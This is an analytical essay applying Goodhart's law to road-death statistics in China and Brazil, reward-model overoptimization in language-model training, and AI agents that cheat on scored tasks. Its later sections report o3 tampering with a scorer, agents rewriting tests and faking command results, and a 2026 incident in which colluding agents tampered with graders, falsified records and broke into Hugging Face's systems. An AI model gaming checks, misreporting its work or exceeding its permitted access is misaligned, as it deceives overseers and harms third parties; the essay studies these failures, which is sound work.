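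The true number of road deaths in China is still very uncertain. The police counted 63,194 in 2018, according to *Visualization and Analysis of Global Vision Zero Studies and Policy Orientation*. In its 2018 report, the WHO estimated 256,180, more than four times the 58,022 that China had reported, according to *World Health Organization's estimates of death related to road traffic crashes*. The rate that Chen and colleagues give for 2021 would mean roughly 155,000 deaths, far from both the police count and the WHO estimate.

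### Brazil missed deaths but got the trend right

Brazil's official count of road deaths is also too low, but the decline it recorded appears to have been real. The count, which comes from death certificates, was 31,945 in 2019. That year, Brazil's compulsory motor insurance scheme paid 40,721 claims for deaths in crashes, 27.5 percent more. Fraud could not explain the difference, since the insurer identified only 553 fraudulent claims.

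*Assessing discrepancies in estimates of road traffic deaths in Brazil* (Bhalla, Job and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the shortfall to vague death certificates. In 2019, for instance, Brazil recorded 11,822 deaths as an unspecified event of undetermined intent. The researchers divided such deaths among the specific causes they could have had, in proportion to how common each cause was for people of the same age group and sex. If road crashes made up 40 percent of the clearly recorded deaths from those causes, the researchers assigned 40 percent of the vague deaths to road crashes. After a small allowance for unregistered deaths, their estimate was 31 percent above the official count and close to the number of insurance claims.

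The method assumes that a road death is as likely as any other death to get a vague certificate, which may not be true. A separate study that matched death certificates to police and hospital records in five Brazilian cities found that the official system missed 4.2 percent of road deaths in Curitiba and 33.5 percent in Teresina. Still, the undercount had stayed about the same size for two decades, so it had little effect on the trend. Between 2012 and 2018, road deaths fell by 27 percent in the official count and by 25 percent after the corrections.

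The Global Burden of Disease study had estimated Brazil's decline at less than 10 percent. It used the same death certificates, but its final model did not closely follow the changes in them. The study's agreement with police figures for China is therefore less reassuring. A model built on many countries may not reflect a change in one of them, so it is a poor substitute for a second set of records.

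Brazil's undercount isn't a Goodhart failure, because nobody's effort to improve the number caused it. Doctors in Brazilian hospitals may leave the cause of death vague because they lack the authority to determine it without a police report, and they have no obvious reason to want a lower total. The verdict on adversarial failure is "not triggered", although the pressure was also much weaker than in China. The Global Road Safety Facility's *GRSF-Funded Study Reveals Alarming Costs of Road Traffic Injuries in Brazil* (2025) reports that the earlier progress has since reversed, with more than 34,000 deaths in 2023.

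### A second count that nobody used

The two countries differ less in how many deaths each count missed than in who did the counting. Superiors judged Chinese officials by deaths the officials themselves reported. This arrangement is just as risky with an AI agent that can alter its own grader. *Evaluating the Impact of Criminalizing Drunk Driving on Road-Traffic Injuries in Guangzhou* avoided the problem. It used emergency-service records instead of police records, partly because the emergency service had no reduction target to meet.

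China had separate estimates of road deaths the whole time, which the Ministry of Health had published since 2002. The government rarely used them for this purpose because road safety belonged to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The central government may not have minded. Fisman and Wang point out that if its real aim was to limit public discontent, a steady fall in reported deaths would have been enough, whether or not fewer people were dying.

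Judging officials by the death certificates would have removed their reason to delay a death until the eighth day, but it would have given them a new reason to pressure doctors. Families hand the certificates to the local police, who pass them to the health authorities, so the second count might not have stayed accurate for long once promotions depended on it.

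## Language models trained against a learned reward

China has no reliable count of accidental deaths to check the official totals against, but researchers who study language models can set up an experiment in which the goal, the proxy and the optimization pressure are all numbers, and plot them against one another.

The proxy is a score from a *reward model*. To build this model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a model to predict those choices. The reward model can then score any answer, including those no person will read. Developers use the scores to improve the model that writes the answers, called the *policy*.

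Developers can optimize against a learned reward in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In *reinforcement learning*, each round of training changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the next round starts from the changed policy. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when the reward model is built from human choices.

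### A gold model in place of people

Asking people to judge every stage of every training run would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true quality of an answer. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train and test smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

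To measure optimization pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one:

KL = sum over all answers of P × log(P / Q)

Here P is the probability that the optimized policy gives an answer, and Q is the probability that the original policy gives it. KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The researchers worked with its square root, which they called d, and found that two curves fitted the gold score well:

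best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The number α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first curve, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1 and peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 answers. It falls back to 0.75 at d = 3 and to zero at d = 4, where the chosen answers are no better than the policy's first attempts, even though the proxy score is higher than ever.

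Getting to d = 4 by sampling would mean choosing the best of about 24 million answers, which nobody would do for a chatbot. Reinforcement learning covers such distances much more easily, because each step starts from where the last one ended. It also needs more distance to achieve the same effect. In the second curve β multiplies only log d, so with the same α and β the peak would not come until d is about 20. (Gao and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each method, so this only compares the shapes.)

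The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the old data. The models were small by current standards, so the specific numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, meaning that the gold score declined less under optimization. More training data also helped once a reward model had more than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

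### Sorting the decline into the four failures

Gao and colleagues themselves matched their results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants, beginning with regressional failure. If the proxy differs from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score must keep rising as the proxy score rises. In the experiments it eventually fell, so such noise could not be the whole explanation.

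They suggest using the best-of-n curve to separate the regressional failure from the extremal one. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If β were zero, the gold score would too, but with a smaller slope, and the difference between the slopes is the regressional part. They expect the rest of the loss, which the β term describes, to be mostly extremal, because the policy has moved to kinds of answers that the reward model never saw in training.

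Suppose the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of d, with α and β as before. At d = 2 the proxy score is 3, and regressional and extremal error each subtract 1, leaving a gold score of 1. At d = 4 the proxy score is 6, but regressional error subtracts 2 and extremal error subtracts 4, leaving a gold score of 0. Extremal loss grows with the square of the distance, so it is easy to overlook at first but dominates later.

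They use answer length as an example of both extremal and causal failure. In the extremal version, longer answers were always better in the training pairs, so the reward model scores longer answers higher without limit, and the policy keeps adding words after they stop helping. A few overlong answers in the training pairs should fix this. In the causal version, well-informed answers tend to be both long and good, so the reward model again scores longer answers higher, and the policy adds words without adding information. Fixing this requires training pairs that differ in length but contain the same information.

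Under Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart should do more harm in reinforcement learning, which makes answers longer, than in best-of-n sampling, which only picks among existing answers. The evidence is mixed. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

Padding is a practical problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports that Singhal and colleagues found responses got steadily longer during training, and that length explained much of the improvement in standard RLHF. People often prefer long answers because they look thorough. The verdict on this causal failure is "damaging", because much of the apparent improvement in answers was only added length.

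For adversarial failure the verdict is "untested". Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their curves might break down for models that were. (Far more capable agents have since cheated deliberately on scored tasks, which is a different kind of case.)

### Why the rarest errors matter most

Separate theoretical work examines when optimizing an imperfect score does any harm. That depends largely on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They become rarer extremely fast in a bell curve, but more slowly than any exponential decay in a heavy-tailed distribution, where a single enormous error is therefore always a realistic possibility.

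Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One reward model adds a bell-curve error of the same size to every answer. Another scores 9,999 answers in 10,000 perfectly but gives the remaining one between 10 and 100 extra points, whatever its quality. The average true quality of the winning answer is then:

| Answers to choose from | Small errors everywhere | Rare, huge errors |
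|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

With 100 answers, the second reward model is clearly better. Its overall correlation with quality is also higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.71. But with 100,000 answers, its scores for about ten will have a huge error, and one of those ten nearly always gets the highest score. Someone who tested both models on a few hundred answers would probably have chosen the wrong one.

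El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked this out for several distributions. With bell-curve errors, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates fades very slowly as selection gets stricter, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, that correlation turns negative and stricter selection does harm. By their rule of thumb for that case, a score with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for picking roughly the top seventh of candidates, and picking the top 1 percent requires 0.99995.

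They suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users could create such errors. In a simulation, they drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and judged them by a measure that underestimated how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. The measure's correlation with the goal was 0.8. The version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They describe this as a toy model, but a correlation of 0.8 would look respectable in most evaluations.

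Developers usually try to limit such problems with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points from the reward as the policy moves away from the original, measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward overrates the original policy's answers by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A new policy that gives answers overrated by more than 1,000 points 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives answers overrated by more than a million points 0.001 percent of the time, it gains the same 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003, so the penalty is almost nothing. The other 99,999 answers in 100,000 are no better or worse than before.

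The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly found ordinary-looking distributions. They then searched for strings of text with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, and the original policy was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of more than 13 from the original. They could not search every possible string, but these results are fairly reassuring about the reward models of that time.

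If errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, the theory predicts that the goal should never decline, yet Gao and colleagues saw it decline. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but it makes errors only on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so strong optimization ends up with average quality.

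*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines this dependence. When goal and error both follow bell curves, the dependence doesn't matter much. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising even as its correlation with the score falls toward zero, which is the "benign" outcome of the title. In a heavy-tailed example where large errors tend to come with poor outcomes, optimization drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner. So "thin tails are safe" is only a rule of thumb, and it matters at least as much which answers the errors fall on.

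### What recent training runs look like

Nobody publishes how often commercial training runs go past their peak, so surveys and experiments are the best guide. Wang and colleagues report the same pattern of the proxy rising while quality stalls or falls in RLHF, best-of-n sampling and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred answers without a separate reward model. With DPO, it can appear during the first pass through the training data. Wang and colleagues call the pattern a "structural guarantee", which seems too strong because the theory includes cases where the goal never falls.

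Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most detailed recent experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained policies to write stories, using judges that compare two stories and choose the better one. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on votes on stories posted on Reddit, and matched the votes on 79 percent of new pairs. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some giving only a verdict and others writing out their reasoning first.

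The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. But policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies also fell further after their peak under reasoning judges, by an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 under verdict-only judges. With drops of this size, the gold model would prefer the peak version to the final one about 68 percent of the time under reasoning judges and 59 percent under verdict-only judges.

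More training could make a judge less useful for training policies. A reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained better policies than a later version of itself with 82.3 percent accuracy. Accuracy on existing stories measures how well a judge predicts, but it is a much weaker guide to what will happen once a policy starts changing its stories to score higher. Similarly, frequent early heartbeats predicted death but were a bad guide to treatment.

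Two of the best runs, both with judges of 8 billion parameters, did not decline and had their highest rating at the last recorded step. Policy size seemed to matter more than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Under reasoning judges, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and one with 4 billion around step 320, while the smallest were still near their best at the end. The two findings may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL and Raychev and colleagues counted training steps. A larger policy might cover the same KL distance in fewer steps.

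The gold ratings may also have been too high. In one of the highly rated verdict-only runs, 94 percent of the sampled stories began with the same opening line. Few readers would call that good writing, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect repetition across the whole sample. Gao and colleagues had warned about this second gap, between the gold labels and what people want. Experiments with a gold model cannot measure it.

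Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell from 50 percent to 7.2 percent, because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 percent. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model usually reached the limit before giving an answer. It was right on about 66 percent of the roughly 35 questions it did answer.

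This handmade score ignored correctness, so it was much easier to exploit than a learned reward model. Padding raised the score without improving the answer, which is causal failure. The damage became severe only when responses reached the length limit, and that change of regime makes the failure extremal as well. A KL penalty applied throughout but did not prevent the damage.

### Remedies during training

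A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves without steering it in a good direction. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Too strong a penalty can also limit improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in their method, the gold rating peaked at about 380 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest.

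Stopping early works if developers know when to stop. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the gap between the score and what the developers want. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimization. Their premise is reasonable, and the different peaks for larger and smaller policies support it. A stopping point found on a small model may be far too late for a large one. But chatbot developers often don't need to know the turning point in advance, because they can save copies of the policy during training, test them, and go back to the best one. Maier and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that resist correction, where going back might no longer be possible.

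The tests have to come from outside the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments that played no part in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Such checks need to be bigger than they often are. Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred those from the verdict-only runs in 42 of them, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Telling a true preference rate of 52.5 percent from 50 percent would take about 1,600 comparisons. Choosing the best of 47 saved versions also brings regressional error back in. (Raychev and colleagues also reported the average of each run's top five, which reduces this problem.)

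Extremal failure is therefore "contained" for developers who keep an independent check and act on it. It would be "damaging" for anyone who watches only the reward score, because the score keeps rising after quality starts to fall.

Better data moves the turning point itself, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies on anything from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory says that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

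√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow. More optimization helps until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data does. Ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. But going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41 percent.

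The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, however, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Developers can also retrain the reward model during training, using fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers. If they divide a run into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' second curve implies a gain of βd log k. Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so the first few rounds help most. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, later work by Wolf and colleagues also found that retraining slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues think retraining does not reduce the regressional part.

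Another option is to use several reward models at once, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests as a way to average out errors. This should work well against errors that differ between models, but it cannot do much about errors they share. For example, if every reward model has learned from the same raters to score long answers highly, their average score for long answers will also be high.

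Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and consider every possible goal that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do well on the worst of them. If the true goal is in that set, then, measured in standard deviations,

true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the gain on the proxy and χ² is another measure of how far the policy's behaviour has moved from that of the original. Take r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 5, the true improvement is at least 1.36. If the policy had to move much further for the same gain, so that χ² is 29, the guarantee drops to −0.38 and the policy may have got worse.

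In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that only penalised distance. However, the guarantee doesn't hold if training leads a policy to behaviour the original policy never showed, because the correlation r doesn't cover situations that never came up.

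## AI agents that cheat on scored tasks

Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to cheat on purpose, but some newer models do. They often work as *AI agents*, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. A program called the scorer then marks the work. The score is the proxy, and the goal is software that does what somebody asked for or, in a test, an accurate measurement of what the model can do. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises its score without doing the task.

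### Flaws found by accident and flaws used on purpose

A system can exploit a flawed score without being adversarial. The boat-racing program that circled through the same reward markers knew nothing about races, so it could not tell that its designers wanted it to finish one. Training had reinforced whatever movements scored points. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contrasts that program with modern language models, which can describe what their users want and which behaviour is undesirable. (METR is an organisation that tests what AI models can do.)

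The adversarial label should apply only to a system that acts on the way people score it, against an intention it can recognise. Its actions can show whether it was working on the scorer or on the task. Evidence that it recognised the intention can come from its answers to questions about its conduct, the reasoning it writes before acting (its *chain of thought*), and how it responds to clearer instructions. All of this evidence can mislead, since a model may describe its actions wrongly or act without writing any reasoning.

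The incentive also differs from the human cases. Chinese officials who stayed under the death ceiling protected their chances of promotion, but a model gains nothing from a high score in METR's tests because the score isn't used to train it. METR treats cheating on these tests as a sign of what the model learned earlier, when high scores did shape its behavior.

### METR's tests of o3

In 2025 METR ran o3, an OpenAI model, on two sets of tasks in software and AI research. It found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one set, HCAST. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on the other, RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks may also have been harder. In one run, METR asked for a faster program,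 and o3 submitted one that copied the correct answer from the scorer and stopped the scorer from timing it properly.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently described its cheating as what the user wanted.

Clearer instructions made little difference. METR added four different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR expected the model to recognize this as contrived. A small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, also found that clarifying the instructions did not help. But a different instruction, which gave more detail about the situation,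 cut cheating from 10 of 10 runs to 3 of 10, a drop that would happen by chance only about three times in a thousand.

METR's human testers could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them, so the comparison makes the model look somewhat worse than it should.

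The true rates were probably higher. METR looked for cheating by reading runs with suspiciously high scores and by having another AI model flag suspicious runs. In a check on an older model, the first method found three cases and the second found four, with two in common, so METR found five in all. A standard way to estimate the total from such an overlap gives 3 × 4 / 2, or six cases. That estimate assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. Both could easily miss subtle cheating, in which case six would be too low.

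### Tests that only a cheat can pass

METR had to judge whether each suspicious run was really cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by changing the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the tasks' written descriptions. If the description implied that the answer was 2, for example, a changed test might demand 3. The agents had instructions to follow the description, so they could pass only by disobeying.

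OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of realistic tasks involving many files when the researchers had changed one expected answer, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with one changed answer. Some agents rewrote the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others instead wrote programs that behaved differently when tested.

These rates are for agents with strict instructions to stop and report any flawed tests. With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the puzzles with contradictory tests, compared with 1 percent under the strict ones. The 92 percent is weak evidence of adversarial behaviour, because the instructions to follow the description and to pass all the tests conflicted, and a human programmer might well assume that the tests show what the boss wants. The 54 percent on realistic tasks is much stronger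 evidence, because the agents had permission to stop.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a task by sending a message that asked for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating on the realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore seems to have depended on having no easy way to give up.

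Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their performance, though they could still write programs that treated the tests as special cases. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42 to 65 percent on the realistic tasks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

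Evaluators have also set impossible tasks by accident. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. AISI misconfigured one of these exercises, making it impossible to solve. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

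A similar situation at OpenAI in July 2026 ended much worse. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must obtain a flag by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited in that way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what followed.

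OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them, many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags.

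Submitting those flags would have earned the agents full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. Although OpenAI ran no such check, the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat the one they expected, by replacing the programs they were supposed to attack, tampering with the scorer, or falsifying the record of their own actions.

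About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data and internal systems. METR examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. Around 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents acted on how they expected people to score them, although they were wrong about the scoring.

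The agents also recognised that nobody wanted them to hack Hugging Face. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended weakness, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

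At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rare, though one agent described a malicious code change to Hugging Face as routine diagnostics.

METR's account has serious limits. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from the report. Commenters on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued against calling such a report independent. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. This casts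 more doubt on the account of the agents' motives than on the counts of agents and messages, which are easier to check against the records.

### Why one model cheats far more than another

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

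The ranking of the models that cheated least may be partly luck. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one version, each model had 125 runs, so 0.8 percent would be one run and 4.1 percent about five. That difference could easily be chance, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is too large to be chance. Someone who picked the model with the lowest rate and expected it to cheat only 0.8 percent of the time would risk a regressional error.

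Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs, so rates vary within a company as well as between companies. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that the details of training, including training meant to make models follow their developers' intentions, strongly affect the rate. This seems right, and it means that developers can reduce cheating, though the comparisons do not show which part of the training made the difference.

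A low rate could also mean that a model cheats in ways that are harder to detect. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. It suggests fixing the scorer instead. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder to train a model on them, but a public ranking gives developers a new number to improve.

Evaluators have to check for cheating because they can't rely on models to disclose it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI tested five models. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought.

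### A goal, a habit or bad instructions

Bad instructions explain some of the cheating. Stricter wording nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on the short puzzles, and OpenAI's agents might never have looked for one another if ExploitGym had contained only solvable tasks. But o3 kept cheating after METR told it not to, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear limits and often acknowledged that they were breaking them. Poor instructions and impossible tasks seem to affect how often agents cheat more than whether they are disposed to cheat.

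A habit of raising scores, learned in training, fits more of the evidence. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave o3 false beliefs about what its graders rewarded. The model's behaviour followed the grader more closely as reinforcement learning went on. The OpenAI agents also made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, even though a scorer that read their transcripts could have read those too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. If so, the agents were hiding only the kind of thing that had affected their scores in training.

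The best evidence that the agents had a goal beyond their own scores is that some ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. But many of these agents had already seen the flag by forbidden means and assumed that the scorer would fail them, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some situations, according to one researcher. The investigators could not examine the training, so they could not determine whether the agents had such a goal.

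In Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect, even an agent whose only goal is a high score has reason to exploit any route to it that the regulator overlooked. A trained habit of cheating is therefore enough to call the failure adversarial. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would be different because they would pursue a good score as a means to something else, and none of these incidents establishes that an agent did so. The habit may still lead to misbehaviour beyond scored tasks. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

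### Which route the cheating took

Most of the cheating was causal failure. An agent that rewrites a test or interferes with a scorer is manipulating the metric. Skill normally produces the answer, and the answer produces the score, so an agent that copies the answer is using an intermediary. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that the evaluators did not intend it to have and that would not be available in the setting they are imitating.

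| Behaviour | Route | Does "adversarial" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| o3 interfered with METR's scorer | Metric manipulation | Yes, where o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention |
| Agents rewrote tests in ImpossibleBench | Metric manipulation | Yes, since every version of the instructions forbade it |
| Agents wrote programs that treated those tests as special cases | Intermediary | Yes under strict instructions, doubtful under loose ones |
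| Agents worked out ExploitGym's flags | Intermediary | Yes, since the instructions allowed only the intended weakness |
| Agents faked the results of their own commands | Metric manipulation, in small trials | Yes |

Impossible tasks add an extremal failure, in which the relationship between score and skill changes under new conditions. A pass usually indicates skill on a solvable task, but on an impossible one it can only indicate cheating or a faulty test. Zhong and colleagues made tasks impossible deliberately, whereas nobody intended it in ExploitGym. Noise was not the main cause of any of these incidents.

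The adversarial label fits some other cases badly. One of METR's tasks allowed only a few kinds of operation, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion increased free storage as requested and harmed the other team, but it could have been careless.

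The verdict on the cheating METR detected in 2025 is "contained", because METR removes such runs from the capability results it publishes. The verdict on the July 2026 incident is "damaging", because the agents broke into another company's systems while trying to obtain a false score. They may never have obtained one, since many of them stopped before submitting anything.

### Twelve hundred agents in five days

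The agents worked faster than any group in the human cases. English hospitals took about two years to double their use of the palliative care code, and Toyota took about two years to strengthen one side of the RAV4. The first message on the agents' main board appeared on the night of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon more than 90 percent of the agents then active on the board had joined the attack.

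The agents also cooperated more freely than people did. Chinese officials competed for promotion, so they had reason to expose one another's false figures. METR noticed no agents pursuing only their own task and leaving the work to others. One agent took over an earlier agent's notes and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that were running out of time passed on what they knew.

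The agents wasted much of this effort. They duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and made confident predictions that proved false. In the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and no agent on the board established that the real scorer would have accepted the flags they already had.

Large numbers of agents also make a low cheating rate less reassuring. If each of n agents independently cheats with probability p, then

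chance that at least one cheats = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gray Swan's lowest rate, 0.8 percent, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of 300 agents cheats, and with 1,200 agents it is almost certain. Most of this cheating would be minor, and rates on test scenarios may not carry over to other work. But if agents can communicate, only one has to find a way in. In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for all the others.

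## Which failures the metrics escaped and which AI faces more strongly

The table covers eleven measures that people used to guide decisions, followed by the two AI cases. Where an agent caused a failure, the adversarial column gives the verdict on the agent, and the column for the mechanism it used usually has a verdict too. All the verdicts are inferences, and "untested" is the least certain because it depends on judging how hard anyone tried to optimize the measure.

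| Measure | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British road deaths, national total | Not triggered: chance is only about 2.5 percent | Not triggered for pedestrians, possibly under way for serious injuries | Damaging, if the goal was streets children could use | Not triggered for deaths, untested for serious injuries |
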